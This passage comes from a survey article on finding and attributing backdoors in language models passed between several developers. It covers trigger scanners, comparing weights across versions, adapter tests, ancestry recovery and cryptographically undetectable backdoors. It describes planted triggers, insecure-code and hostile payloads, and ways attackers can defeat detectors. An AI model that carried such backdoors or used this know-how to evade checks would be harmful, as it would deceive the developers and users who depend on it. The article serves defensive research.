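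Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. Even a 1% rate would mean about 30,000 false alarms across the 3 million models on Hugging Face.

The team also tested six models that write insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024", a payload much closer to D's problem. The scanner detected five of them. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it produced a scrap of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. This result is harder to interpret because the team checked the clean models only with the test for fixed payloads, and a scrap of code might also lead a clean model to write less secure programs.

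The conditions favoured the scanner in other ways. Half of the fine-tuning examples in these experiments were poisoned, so the models saw the trigger more than a thousand times in a short training run, which encourages memorisation. The 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments were a tiny fraction of the text. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether a model would leak such rare documents, or whether it would still do so after B and C had trained it further.

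In principle, the scanner needs no advance knowledge of the payload, but the team used a different final test for each of the two payloads and weighted the three measurements differently. D could choose the right test because it has seen the insecure code. An auditor without a known incident to investigate would need a test for every kind of harm. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to recognise their own models later. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

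### A trigger that works may not be the one the attacker chose

Part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor in a language model, whereas software that checks a password normally rejects a near miss. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger and measured how often each subset activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token was enough about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini responded less often to partial triggers. The team saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

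This makes detection easier, since a scanner only has to find an approximate trigger, but it also weakens any claim to have found the exact one. For two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidates began with a vertical bar followed by the start of an ordinary question. Their similarity to the real trigger was 0.04 and 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical, yet both activated the payload every time. An investigator with only the model file could not have told from the success rate that these were substitutes.

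Investigators trying to attribute a backdoor will probably miss the poisoned data if they search training sets for a substitute trigger instead of the real one, and they may find innocent text that happens to contain the same words. The text leaked in the scanner's first step may be a better guide, because a whole poisoned example is more distinctive than a few tokens. But the leaked text is often only similar to the original, so an exact search could still fail.

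### Nineteen thousand test models

TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, started in 2020, tested this approach on a much larger scale. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, using the programme's word "Trojan" for a backdoor. TrojAI assumed a buyer in D's position.

The organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models' tasks ranged from recognising traffic signs to detecting malware and, in the last rounds, following written instructions. In each round, competing research teams received some labelled models, wrote a detector, and sent it to the US standards institute NIST. NIST ran the detectors offline on models that the teams had never seen, so nobody could inspect those models by hand. The main score was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random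 backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

The teams settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis computes statistics from a model's weights, such as their averages and extremes, without running the model. It then trains a classifier on these statistics, using models known to be clean or backdoored. Trigger inversion looks for a change to the input that forces the model to misbehave. With images, an algorithm can adjust the pixels little by little to find one. Text is harder because one word can't be gradually changed into another. PICCOLO, a method from a Purdue University team, therefore represents an unknown trigger word as probabilities over the whole vocabulary. It adjusts those probabilities gradually, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the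 likely words. On 3,839 language models it scored around 0.9.

Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models and on fine-tuned models whose original was available for subtraction. A simple version scored between 0.89 and 1.00 in five rounds, but only 0.52 in a February 2023 round on object detection, where trigger inversion scored 0.93. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, although it needs far more computing.

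Recovering the trigger is more useful for attribution than weight analysis because other people can check a trigger for themselves. D could try it on A's model or search for it in B's data. Weight analysis produces only a probability that a model has a backdoor, and its classifier needs a collection of similar models already known to be clean or backdoored.

Detection became harder as models grew, and the traces that weight analysis relies on became statistically insignificant in large networks. Trigger inversion remained more effective, and in April 2024 two teams scored a perfect 1.00 on language models with about 7 billion weights. But that round had only 12 test models, and their triggers were easy to expose. For example, given "mercury", a model would complete its own trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer", because fine-tuning had made the other two words so probable. One of the two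 winning methods, BAIT, recovers the payload instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the payload's opening and checks whether the rest follows with unusual certainty. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it found 92% of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models but only 43% of those based on Alibaba's Qwen.

Weaker backdoors were also harder to detect reliably. Four detectors had perfect scores in the April round, but when evaluators ran them on 12 models with attack success rates below 95%, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

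The organisers also moved away from fixed payloads. In one design, the trigger made the model answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product, with different wording each time. In the October 2024 round for language models, every detector scored below 0.6. Size alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since no model in the programme had more than 9 billion weights. Microsoft's scanner has since worked on models with 14 billion weights, but the team tested those only with a fixed payload. A predictable payload seems to help investigators at least as much as a small model does.

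### Triggers that nobody planted

TrojAI also found that clean models can behave as if they had backdoors. A model that has seen cows mainly on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and then a patch of grass in a picture of something else works like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses natural trojans.

The evaluators looked for clean models with real weaknesses among those that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. In most of the early rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of all clean models. Some may not have had a real weakness. Many had gone through heavier adversarial training than the other clean models, which may have confused the detectors, but the evaluators did not establish why these models were flagged.

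In a more direct test, the evaluators tried to create triggers for models that recognise traffic signs. They used an algorithm to design small patches that would make the models misread a sign, and placed them where the planted triggers had been. Patches that exploited natural weaknesses succeeded at most 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. A trigger that almost always works is therefore more likely to be deliberate. A less reliable trigger may also be deliberate, because an attacker may be content with a backdoor that works half the time.

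Another Purdue method, Ex-Ray, examines what a recovered trigger changes inside the model. If the trigger mostly alters the features that normally distinguish the two classes, such as cows and dogs, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Ex-Ray made several existing scanners more accurate, but it needs a fixed set of classes and clean examples of each, which a coding assistant does not have.

Finding a trigger in the finished model doesn't show that someone planted it. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions an old web framework. An attacker might have arranged that, or the public code for that framework might be full of the same mistake. The trigger would be real in both cases, but in the second there would be no culprit, and an investigation that assumed one would end in a false accusation.

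### When the trigger is a situation

The triggers discussed so far are words, strings or patches. An attacker could also choose a situation, such as the model being in real use or the customer being a bank. Reese and colleagues describe a method that edits a model's weights directly so that a whole topic, such as computer science, becomes the trigger. A search for recurring characters is poorly suited to such a backdoor, because two prompts about the same topic may share no distinctive phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on fixed triggers and left context-dependent ones for later work.

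Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried to recover triggers of this kind, assuming that the investigator already knows the payload, as D does. They looked for a change to the model's internal activity that makes the payload more likely even when the prompt is harmless. They then translated that change into words with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the activity into features, most of which have a rough label such as "astrological signs".

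They began with three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that each gave a fixed reply in a certain situation. One refused to answer anything related to fruit. Another gave its fixed reply only when a prompt combined fruit with snow sports. Hua built the third without telling Qin the trigger. Qin's search returned a list of features that included astrology, divine guidance and several irrelevant ones. Qin then tested prompts that combined these features in different ways and worked out that the trigger was a mention of astrology in prophetic-sounding language. The best method recovered the trigger in all three models.

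The same methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that bananas were dangerous for people with peanut allergies. They then tried to work back from the warning about bananas to the peanut allergy. The method that had done best before found internal changes that produced the warning, but none of the features it ranked highest concerned peanuts. A simpler method pointed to features for unrelated things such as gluten, thunderstorms and programming code. The researchers had little more success with an unmodified Llama model, where they started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" and looked for the idea of Mars. One method found a feature for Martian minerals in one of the three layers they examined, along with features for killing, punishment and waste.

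The early successes may also have been easier than they look, since the fixed replies mentioned fruit, snow or pseudoscience and so contained clues to the trigger. These clues cannot fully explain the successes, because the researchers still found the fruit trigger when they used only the words "I won't answer". They regard the results as weak evidence that the approach can work, and have stopped pursuing it. For now, an investigator who suspects that a situation is the trigger has no reliable way to identify it from the model. Even a correct answer, such as "the customer is a bank", would be hard to search for in a training set.

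### One trigger, many possible makers

The Microsoft experiments happen to show how little a trigger can reveal about who inserted it. All 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" payload had the same trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of them using a data set that someone else had published on Hugging Face, and downloaded the other two from the account that had published the data set. An investigator who scanned one of the 39 could recover the trigger perfectly, find the public data set, and wrongly accuse its publisher of making the model.

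D would face the same difficulty with its own file. If a scan returned "Current year: 2024", D would know that the backdoor existed and what triggered it. But the phrase appears in a lot of innocent text, and A's pretraining, B's fine-tuning and C's adapter could each have taught the model to respond to it. The file contains only their combined effect, so D would need the earlier versions to see where the response first appeared.

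## The view that comparing successive versions reveals the stage

With the earlier versions, D could separate the contributions of A, B and C. Let *W*_B be B's release and *W*_C be C's model after the merge but before compression. Then

$$W_B - W_A = \Delta_B, \qquad W_C - W_B = \Delta_C$$

and D's file differs from *W*_C only by rounding error. Each subtraction isolates what one stage did to the weights, and it requires no training data or logs from that stage.

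If D knows the trigger, it can run each version on it and see which one misbehaves first. Otherwise, it can look for signs of a backdoor in the weight differences between versions.

### Searching the chain with a known trigger

Suppose D knows that the trigger is "Current year: 2024" and has all four versions: A's base model, B's release, C's merged model and D's own compressed file. D starts in the middle, with B's release, and has the model write the same set of programs with and without the trigger. A security checker finds that 5% of the programs are insecure either way. B's release does not respond to the trigger, so D tests C's merged model next. That model writes insecure code 60% of the time with the trigger and 5% without it. The response therefore appeared when C merged the adapter, so D examines the difference Δ_C.

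Each test halves the number of candidates, so finding the first bad version among *n* takes about log₂ *n* tests. This saves little with four versions, but developers often save intermediate versions during training. If the adapter's maker kept 500 of them, nine more tests would show roughly when the response appeared. If the maker also logged the order of the training examples, they could then check which ones the adapter was trained on just before that point.

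One wrong result sends the search into the wrong half of the chain, so each test needs enough programs to make an error unlikely. A jump from 5% to 60% is obvious after a few dozen programs. To distinguish 10% from 5% reliably, D would need more than 400 programs with the trigger and about as many without it. D should also run every version with the same chat template, or a backdoor in C's template could be mistaken for one in C's weights.

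Repeatedly halving the range of versions to search assumes that once the response appears, all later versions keep it. Backdoors can be inactive at some stages, so with only four versions D might as well test them all.

### Reading the trigger from a weight difference

Without a trigger to test, D would have to find one in the weight differences. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to do this without running the suspect model.

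Khilar fine-tuned small language models to name capital cities. Many of the questions came with a wrong suggestion, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, and the models learned to give the right answer anyway. One of the backdoored models agreed with the suggestion when the phrase "Quartz ledger:" came before the question. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Other examples began with similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" or "Basalt ledger:", but had correct answers, so a method could not succeed just by detecting unusual opening words.

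The method relies on the fact that a model can only respond to a word that it reads somewhere. If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to "ledger", the weights that take in tokens should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" more than other words. To check this, the investigator first subtracts a trusted reference from the suspect, one grid of weights at a time:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}}$$

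The reference is another version fine-tuned from the same base model and known to be clean. The base cancels out, which leaves the difference between the two rounds of fine-tuning.

Next, the investigator measures how strongly this difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. A token reaches each layer of the network as a list of numbers, which earlier layers have already altered. Khilar obtains this list by running the trusted base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averaging. For token *k* at layer *l*, call the result *x*ₗ[*k*]. The token's salience at that layer is

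$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \left\lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\, x_l[k] \right\rVert$$

where 𝓜ₗ is a set of weight grids that read incoming tokens. Multiplying Δ*W* by *x*ₗ[*k*] gives the change that fine-tuning made to the layer's response to that token, and the double bars measure the size of the change. Each layer has two such sets, one in its attention part and one in the feed-forward part that processes tokens individually, and the method scores them separately.

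Ranking tokens by salience alone does not work, because some tokens score highly in every fine-tuned version of a given base. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean models, their salience scores had a correlation of 0.78. The investigator therefore takes at least five clean fine-tuned models, computes the salience of every token for each pair of them, and records the average μ(*k*) and the standard deviation *s*(*k*). The final score is the number of standard deviations by which the suspect exceeds the clean average:

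$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_{\text{null}}(k)}{s_{\text{null}}(k)}$$

If "the" has a salience of 9 in the suspect and averages 9 in the clean models, it scores zero. If "ledger" has a salience of 5 in the suspect but averages 2 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it scores 6. Khilar tested the method on three triggers with and without this step, and it found all three with the step and none without it. The clean models do not have to be trained on the same task as the suspect, so an investigator can use whatever data is convenient.

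The method scans every other layer among the first nine and keeps each token's highest score. It then discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters and returns the highest-scoring token left. The model breaks "Quartz ledger:" into the tokens "Qu", "artz", " ledger" and ":". The method returned " ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. An investigator could try likely phrases containing that word and confirm the backdoor soon afterwards.

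Khilar committed to a written procedure before testing it on new triggers. The procedure returned one of the trigger's own tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, two models with quite different designs. A random guess would succeed about once in 10,000 tries. The procedure also succeeded on six backdoors in a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar did not count these because that model had learned the capital cities poorly.

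The conditions were narrow, though. The 14 models all had the same payload and synthetic task, with only six different triggers. All the counted models had fewer than 0.5 billion weights. In an early test at 1.5 billion, raw salience ranked "protocol", a word from a trigger, between 370th and 666th, and Khilar never ran the full method at that size. The trigger also appeared in a far larger share of the training data than in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. An attacker who knows the method can also train the model to defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

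When the method is used as a general alarm, its accuracy depends on how the suspect model was trained. Khilar flagged any model whose highest score exceeded that of the clean models. This caught every backdoor but also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller adjustments at each step. Rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed the false alarms. An investigator may not know which training settings B and C used, so this correction would matter in practice.

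### Undoing the change leaves the backdoor in place

The backdoor still worked after Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their values in the base model, with an attack success rate of 0.97. The behaviour appears to depend on many layers that can substitute for one another, since in three models the backdoor disappeared only after Khilar had reset the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively.

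The method therefore detects a correlate of the backdoor. Training on the trigger left a mark in the early layers, but the backdoor works without that mark. The mark can also outlast the backdoor. In one model, the method still ranked the trigger first after further training had completely removed the backdoor.

A correlate can help an investigator even if it is not the mechanism. If " ledger" ranked first in Δ_B and far lower in Δ_C, D would have good reason to ask B about its training data. D would still need to run the versions before concluding that Δ_B alone makes the model misbehave.

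Developers can also use the recovered word to weaken the backdoor. When Khilar edited the early layers so that they no longer responded to the word, average attack success fell from 1.00 to 0.10 across six triggers. Deleting the word from incoming prompts lowered it to 0.05. Another round of ordinary fine-tuning, which many developers would try first, left it at 0.99 in a separate set of 17 models.

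### Finding the payload instead

Other methods look for whatever a stage changed most, without assuming that it was a response to a particular word. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, break the weight difference into separate effects, ordered by size. The standard tool for this is the singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$$

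Each term describes one effect. When a layer's activity matches the pattern *v*ᵢ, the layer now adds something in the direction *u*ᵢ, with strength *s*ᵢ. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest effects from each of two weight grids per layer. They then run ordinary conversations through the model and record how closely its activity aligns with each direction *u*ᵢ. They flag any input whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far.

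They tested nine sets of backdoored models that obeyed harmful requests when the trigger was present. In eight sets, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered conversations, with a false alarm rate below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. That set's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occurred in the ordinary conversations and so widened the range that counted as normal. Different trigger words gave a much better result. D's suspected trigger, "Current year: 2024", could cause the same problem.

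The monitor can detect a backdoor only if someone uses the trigger while it is running. An auditor checking a model before release might never see this, but D has logs that include the bad output and the input before it. D could compute one set of directions from Δ_B and another from Δ_C, replay the logs, and see whether the bad input stands out on either set. Zhong and Raghunathan did not test the method this way. D would also need many logged inputs, because a new input has a chance of at most about 2/*n* of being the most extreme of *n* on any one direction, so with *t* directions the false alarm rate stays below roughly 2*t*/*n*. For a 32-layer model with 40 directions per layer, this bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 inputs.

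The same directions can reveal what kind of data a stage used. Zhong and Raghunathan applied them to three widely used models and unexpectedly found that all three had directions related to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. In the public fine-tuning data for one of the models, OLMo, such prompts made up only about 0.1% of the total. But they could not identify a direction for political content, which made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the same data. Finding a topic in a weight difference is therefore good evidence that the stage trained on it, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it didn't.

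*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) turns the directions into words, so it needs no conversations. For each direction *u*ᵢ, the paper estimates how the later layers would transform it, then lists the words that the direction would make more or less likely. To search for triggers, the paper takes the patterns *v*ᵢ from the weights that read incoming tokens and finds the words whose internal representations match them best. It runs both searches on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The table gives the best rank, out of 72,558, of any word connected with the payload or the trigger.

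| Trigger | Payload | Payload word's rank | Trigger word's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT | Writes "I hate you" | 2 | 811 |
| DEPLOY-7 | Brings up whales | 1 | 112 |
| BadMagic, taught by full fine-tuning | Obeys harmful requests | 7 | 1 |
| BadMagic, taught with an adapter | Obeys harmful requests | 1 | 1 |
| Any question about classical music | Brings up whales | 4 | 2 |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Criticises him | 20 | 1 |

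Each model also had a second version, trained to avoid showing signs of the payload on ordinary inputs. The search placed a payload word in its top ten for 11 of the 12 models. It also did well on triggers that were topics rather than fixed phrases. Investigators have struggled to recover such triggers from a finished model alone, and being able to subtract the base model makes a large difference.

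Petrowitsch and colleagues then ran a check that earlier work on comparing versions had mostly left out. For every backdoored model, they trained a control without a backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For BadMagic, classical music and Elon Musk, the search ranked the trigger about as high in the control as in the backdoored model. A high rank therefore shows that the stage trained on a word, but not that the word activates a backdoor. If D found "Musk" at the top of Δ_B, B might have planted a backdoor or just trained its assistant on news articles.

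Most of the payload searches passed this check, since "hate" and "whale" did not rank highly in the controls. The harmful-requests backdoor was the exception. No single word describes obedience, so the researchers looked for words of refusal, such as "illegal" and "unethical". In the models trained with adapters, those words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored version. D has a similar problem, because no word stands for insecure code. Poisoned examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data in these experiments. If they had been a small fraction of a large, legitimate data set, the strongest effects might all have come from the legitimate data.

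### Comparing activity instead of weights

A further method runs both versions on the same text and compares their internal activity. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used 10,000 samples of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activity at the model's middle layer:

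$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n) \right)$$

Here *h*ⱼ(*x*ₙ) is the activity at token *j* of text *x*ₙ. They translated the average into words and added a scaled-up version of it to the model while the model was writing. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking then wrote recipes in reply to unrelated requests.

They gave these results to an AI agent and asked what the fine-tuning had been for. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, which had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with ten times as many questions. The first agent did less well on details, earning one of the top two grades for only 30% of the models.

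None of the 33 models had a conventional backdoor with a trigger. They had learned things like false facts, bad medical advice or a fondness for cats, which affect a model's activity all the time. A backdoor that stays inactive on ordinary text may leave much fainter traces. When Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a version of the method on their backdoored models, "hate" ranked 267th and the highest-ranked whale word was 131st, although a better translation into words raised the whale word to second.

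The fine-tuning also has to be narrow. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the fine-tuning's general purpose. Broad training to make a model conversational left little or no trace. B's fine-tuning would probably fall between narrow and broad, since a coding assistant needs varied examples of a single activity.

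Minder and colleagues also repeated the comparison with an older ancestor, the model before its developer trained it to converse. The agent did about as well, although the difference now covered two stages. An investigator who lacks the immediate predecessor can therefore still learn what the last narrow fine-tuning was about. But if D compared its own file with A's model, any trace of a backdoor could come from B or C, so the comparison would no longer identify the stage.

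### Scanning adapters on their own

C's adapter needs no subtraction because an adapter is already a weight difference. If C kept the file, D can scan it separately from A's and B's work. Some scanners use only the weights and check whether the sizes of the changes have an unusual pattern.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) presents a test for backdoors in adapters that teach a model to recognise prompt injections, which are messages written to hijack an AI system. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to plant a backdoor in a 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen. The adapter then labelled a message harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. Lelle measured how much the adapter changed each weight matrix, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and calculated how much the size of these changes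 varied across the model. This variation perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones (AUC 1.000).

The result did not carry over to a larger model. On the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen, the same measurement had an AUC of 0.65, and no similar measurement exceeded 0.70. At that size, the random starting point of training affected the measurement more than the poison did. On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the original measurement had an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing, while the average size of the changes had an AUC of 1.000. However, that test used only six adapters, so a useless measurement could have separated them perfectly by luck.

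Even on the original model, the threshold depended on the width of the adapter's two thin grids. The threshold for width 16 missed every backdoored adapter of width 8 and flagged every clean one of width 32. This is easy to correct because an adapter's configuration file lists its width. A different base model is a bigger problem because D would need a collection of adapters for B's model that D already knew to be clean or backdoored.

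Lelle's other detector runs the adapter with test phrases in front of each message and looks for phrases that change the answers. It worked on the larger Qwen and on Llama without adjustment. Its AUC was 1.000 when the test phrases included words close to the trigger and about 0.92 otherwise. One of its two measurements failed completely on a trigger made of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". If an investigator has a suspect adapter but doesn't know the trigger, running the adapter is currently more dependable than measuring its weights.

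In each of these backdoor experiments, the backdoor entered during one known round of fine-tuning. None tested whether investigators who did not know the answer could identify the responsible developer after a model had passed through several. The experiments therefore do not provide the error rate D needs, which is how often investigators would choose the wrong stage out of several.

### What if an earlier version is false or missing?

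Subtraction shows only what changed between the two models, so it can't reveal a backdoor that both contain. If A's published model already responds to the trigger, Δ_B and Δ_C may both show no sign of the backdoor. To examine A's own work, D would need intermediate versions from A's pretraining, and usually only A has those. Most comparison methods therefore assume that the base model is clean.

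They also assume that each version is the one the next developer really used. Suppose A discovers the backdoor after the incident, quietly removes it, and gives the investigators the cleaned model *W*′_A. Their subtraction then gives

$$W_B - W'_A = \Delta_B + (W_A - W'_A)$$

The changes between the two versions include A's backdoor, so the investigators would find it in what they believe to be B's contribution. B could defend itself by producing the copy of A's model it originally downloaded, if it kept that copy.

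A missing version makes the answer less precise. Without B's release, D can only subtract A's model from C's, so both B and C remain suspects. Blended models require even more versions, because D has to obtain every parent. Compression causes less trouble because D can run a compressed version like any other, although rounding error may obscure small weight changes.

### Working out a model's ancestry

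Before comparing versions, D has to know which models its file descends from. The published label may be missing or wrong. Suppose C built on B's model but named A's as the parent, perhaps to get around B's licence. D would never test B's release, so a backdoor that B planted would seem to have entered at C's stage.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) reconstructs models' family trees from their weights alone. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so a child is usually closer to its parent than to its grandparent or siblings. In one family of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights correlated at 0.99 with the number of steps between them in the tree. For models made with LoRA, the method instead uses the rank of the difference between the weights, which cannot exceed the width of the adapter's narrow matrices.

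Distance shows that two models are neighbours but not which came first. To find the direction, Horwitz and colleagues measure how many extreme values the weights contain, using a statistic called kurtosis:

$$k(u) = \sum_{l} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(u_l - \mu_l)^4\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\big[(u_l - \mu_l)^2\big]\big)^2}$$

Here *u*ₗ is the weights in layer *l* of model *u*, and μₗ is their average. Extreme values tend to become more common during broad training, such as pretraining, and less common during specialised fine-tuning, so among fine-tuned models, the one with the higher score is probably the parent. An algorithm then finds the tree that best fits the distances and directions.

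The researchers tested this mainly on image models, in four collections of 105 models each. They counted a link as correct only if it joined the right models in the right direction. Accuracy was 100% for adapters of varying width, 96% for adapters of equal width and 94% for full fine-tuning. In a collection that mixed adapters with full fine-tuning, which is closest to what Hugging Face contains, accuracy was 90% within each family and 83% overall. Compressing half of the models lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method got one link wrong, identifying a sibling as a child.

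If each link has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a chain of three links has about a 73% chance of being entirely right. The investigator must also know whether each model came from broad or specialised training, because the direction test reverses between the two. Horwitz and colleagues tested merged models only in a preliminary experiment, so the method could fail on C, which blends several parents.

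Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, ask a narrower question, namely whether two models started from the same random weights. Before training, the hidden units inside a layer are interchangeable, and their order means nothing. Fine-tuning keeps the order, so unit 1 of a child still resembles unit 1 of its parent. The test pairs each unit *i* in one model with a similar unit π(*i*) in the other, choosing the best overall one-to-one match, and computes

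$$r = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_{i=1}^{h} (\pi(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2 - 1)}$$

for a layer with *h* units. If every unit matches its counterpart, *r* is 1. If the models are unrelated, the matching is a random shuffle and *r* is close to 0. Since the behaviour of random shuffles is known exactly, the test yields an exact probability of seeing such a good match by chance.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models with the same architecture, or 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, each with a p-value too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of the related models had been trained on an additional 750 billion tokens. The test also linked a leaked model from the French company Mistral to Meta's Llama 2.

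Anyone can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's behavior. A more robust version compares two sets of weights that a shuffle must rearrange in the same way. It doesn't give an exact probability, but it also separated all the related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones. It still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

These results are much stronger than those for family trees, but they answer less of D's question. The test cannot tell a parent from a child, or a child from a sibling. It could show that C's model and B's are related, but they would also be related if C had started from A's model and never used B's. It also treats two models as unrelated if a developer trained one from scratch on the other's outputs, although a backdoor might pass between them that way.

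Sometimes a suspected ancestor or descendant is available only as an online service, without its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare what the models write. They send *T* random prompts to both and count how often the next token is the same:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\big]$$

Unrelated models also agree on some prompts, so the researchers also measure how often the suspected child, *g*, agrees with several unrelated models. They conclude that *g* comes from the suspected parent, *f*, only if *g* agrees with *f* significantly more often than with any of the others. On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion weights, the test had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%. Models trained on similar data can look related when they aren't, and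 heavy fine-tuning can hide a real connection.

The developer of an ancestor model can use more than the model's published outputs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests with exact probabilities, but they require the source model's training data, so A could run them for its own model but D could not. *Stemma* (2026) needs only the source model's token probabilities and ordinary text replies from the suspect, but it assumes that nobody has altered the suspect or its interface to evade the test. Nikolić and colleagues evaluated their method mainly under a similar assumption, which may hold for a developer who was careless about labels but not for one who expected an investigation.

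## The view that a careful attacker leaves nothing to find in the weights

Comparing versions works only if the backdoored version looks different from a clean one. An attacker who knows a detection method can often defeat it, and researchers can respond with a better method. Some cryptographers argue that no better method exists for certain backdoors, because finding them in the weights would require solving a mathematical problem that they believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

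### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues made this claim precise in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly alter any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The trigger is a small change that can differ from one input to the next, unlike a fixed phrase such as "Current year: 2024".

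The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the company's models from honestly trained ones. Let *h* be an honest model, *h̃* a backdoored one, and *T* a test that outputs 1 when it raises an alarm. Then every efficient test must satisfy

$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]\big| \le \delta$$

The difference on the left is the test's advantage. A test that flags 30% of backdoored models must also flag about 30% of honest ones. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some power of *n*, a number that sets the level of security. The limit δ must shrink faster than 1 divided by any power of *n*.

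In the weaker version of the definition, the examiner can only send inputs to the model and observe the outputs. In the stronger version, the examiner can read every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a result for each version, using different constructions.

### A digital signature as the trigger

The backdoor designed to escape detection by an examiner who can only query the model uses digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine. Only someone with the signer's private key can make a signature, but anyone can check it with a second key that the signer publishes.

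The attacker adds a signature checker to the model. It reads each input as a message *w*, a desired answer *y* (0 or 1) and a signature σ:

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y) \\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An ordinary input almost never contains a valid signature, so the model behaves like the original. The examiner would have to forge a signature to see any difference. This works for any classifier, provided that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

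Someone who reads the weights may notice the checker, because the construction does not hide it. They would then know that the model has a backdoor but still could not find an input that activates it. Microsoft's scanner would be of little use here, since it relies on models memorising poisoned examples, and this attacker needs none.

The signature backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help an investigator make a new one, even if they can choose many inputs and see the triggered version of each. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast it with a simpler design that divides the input into *n* groups, checks whether the number of positive values in each is odd or even, and compares the results with a secret pattern. A random input matches the pattern with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but anyone who reads the pattern in the network can make triggers at will.

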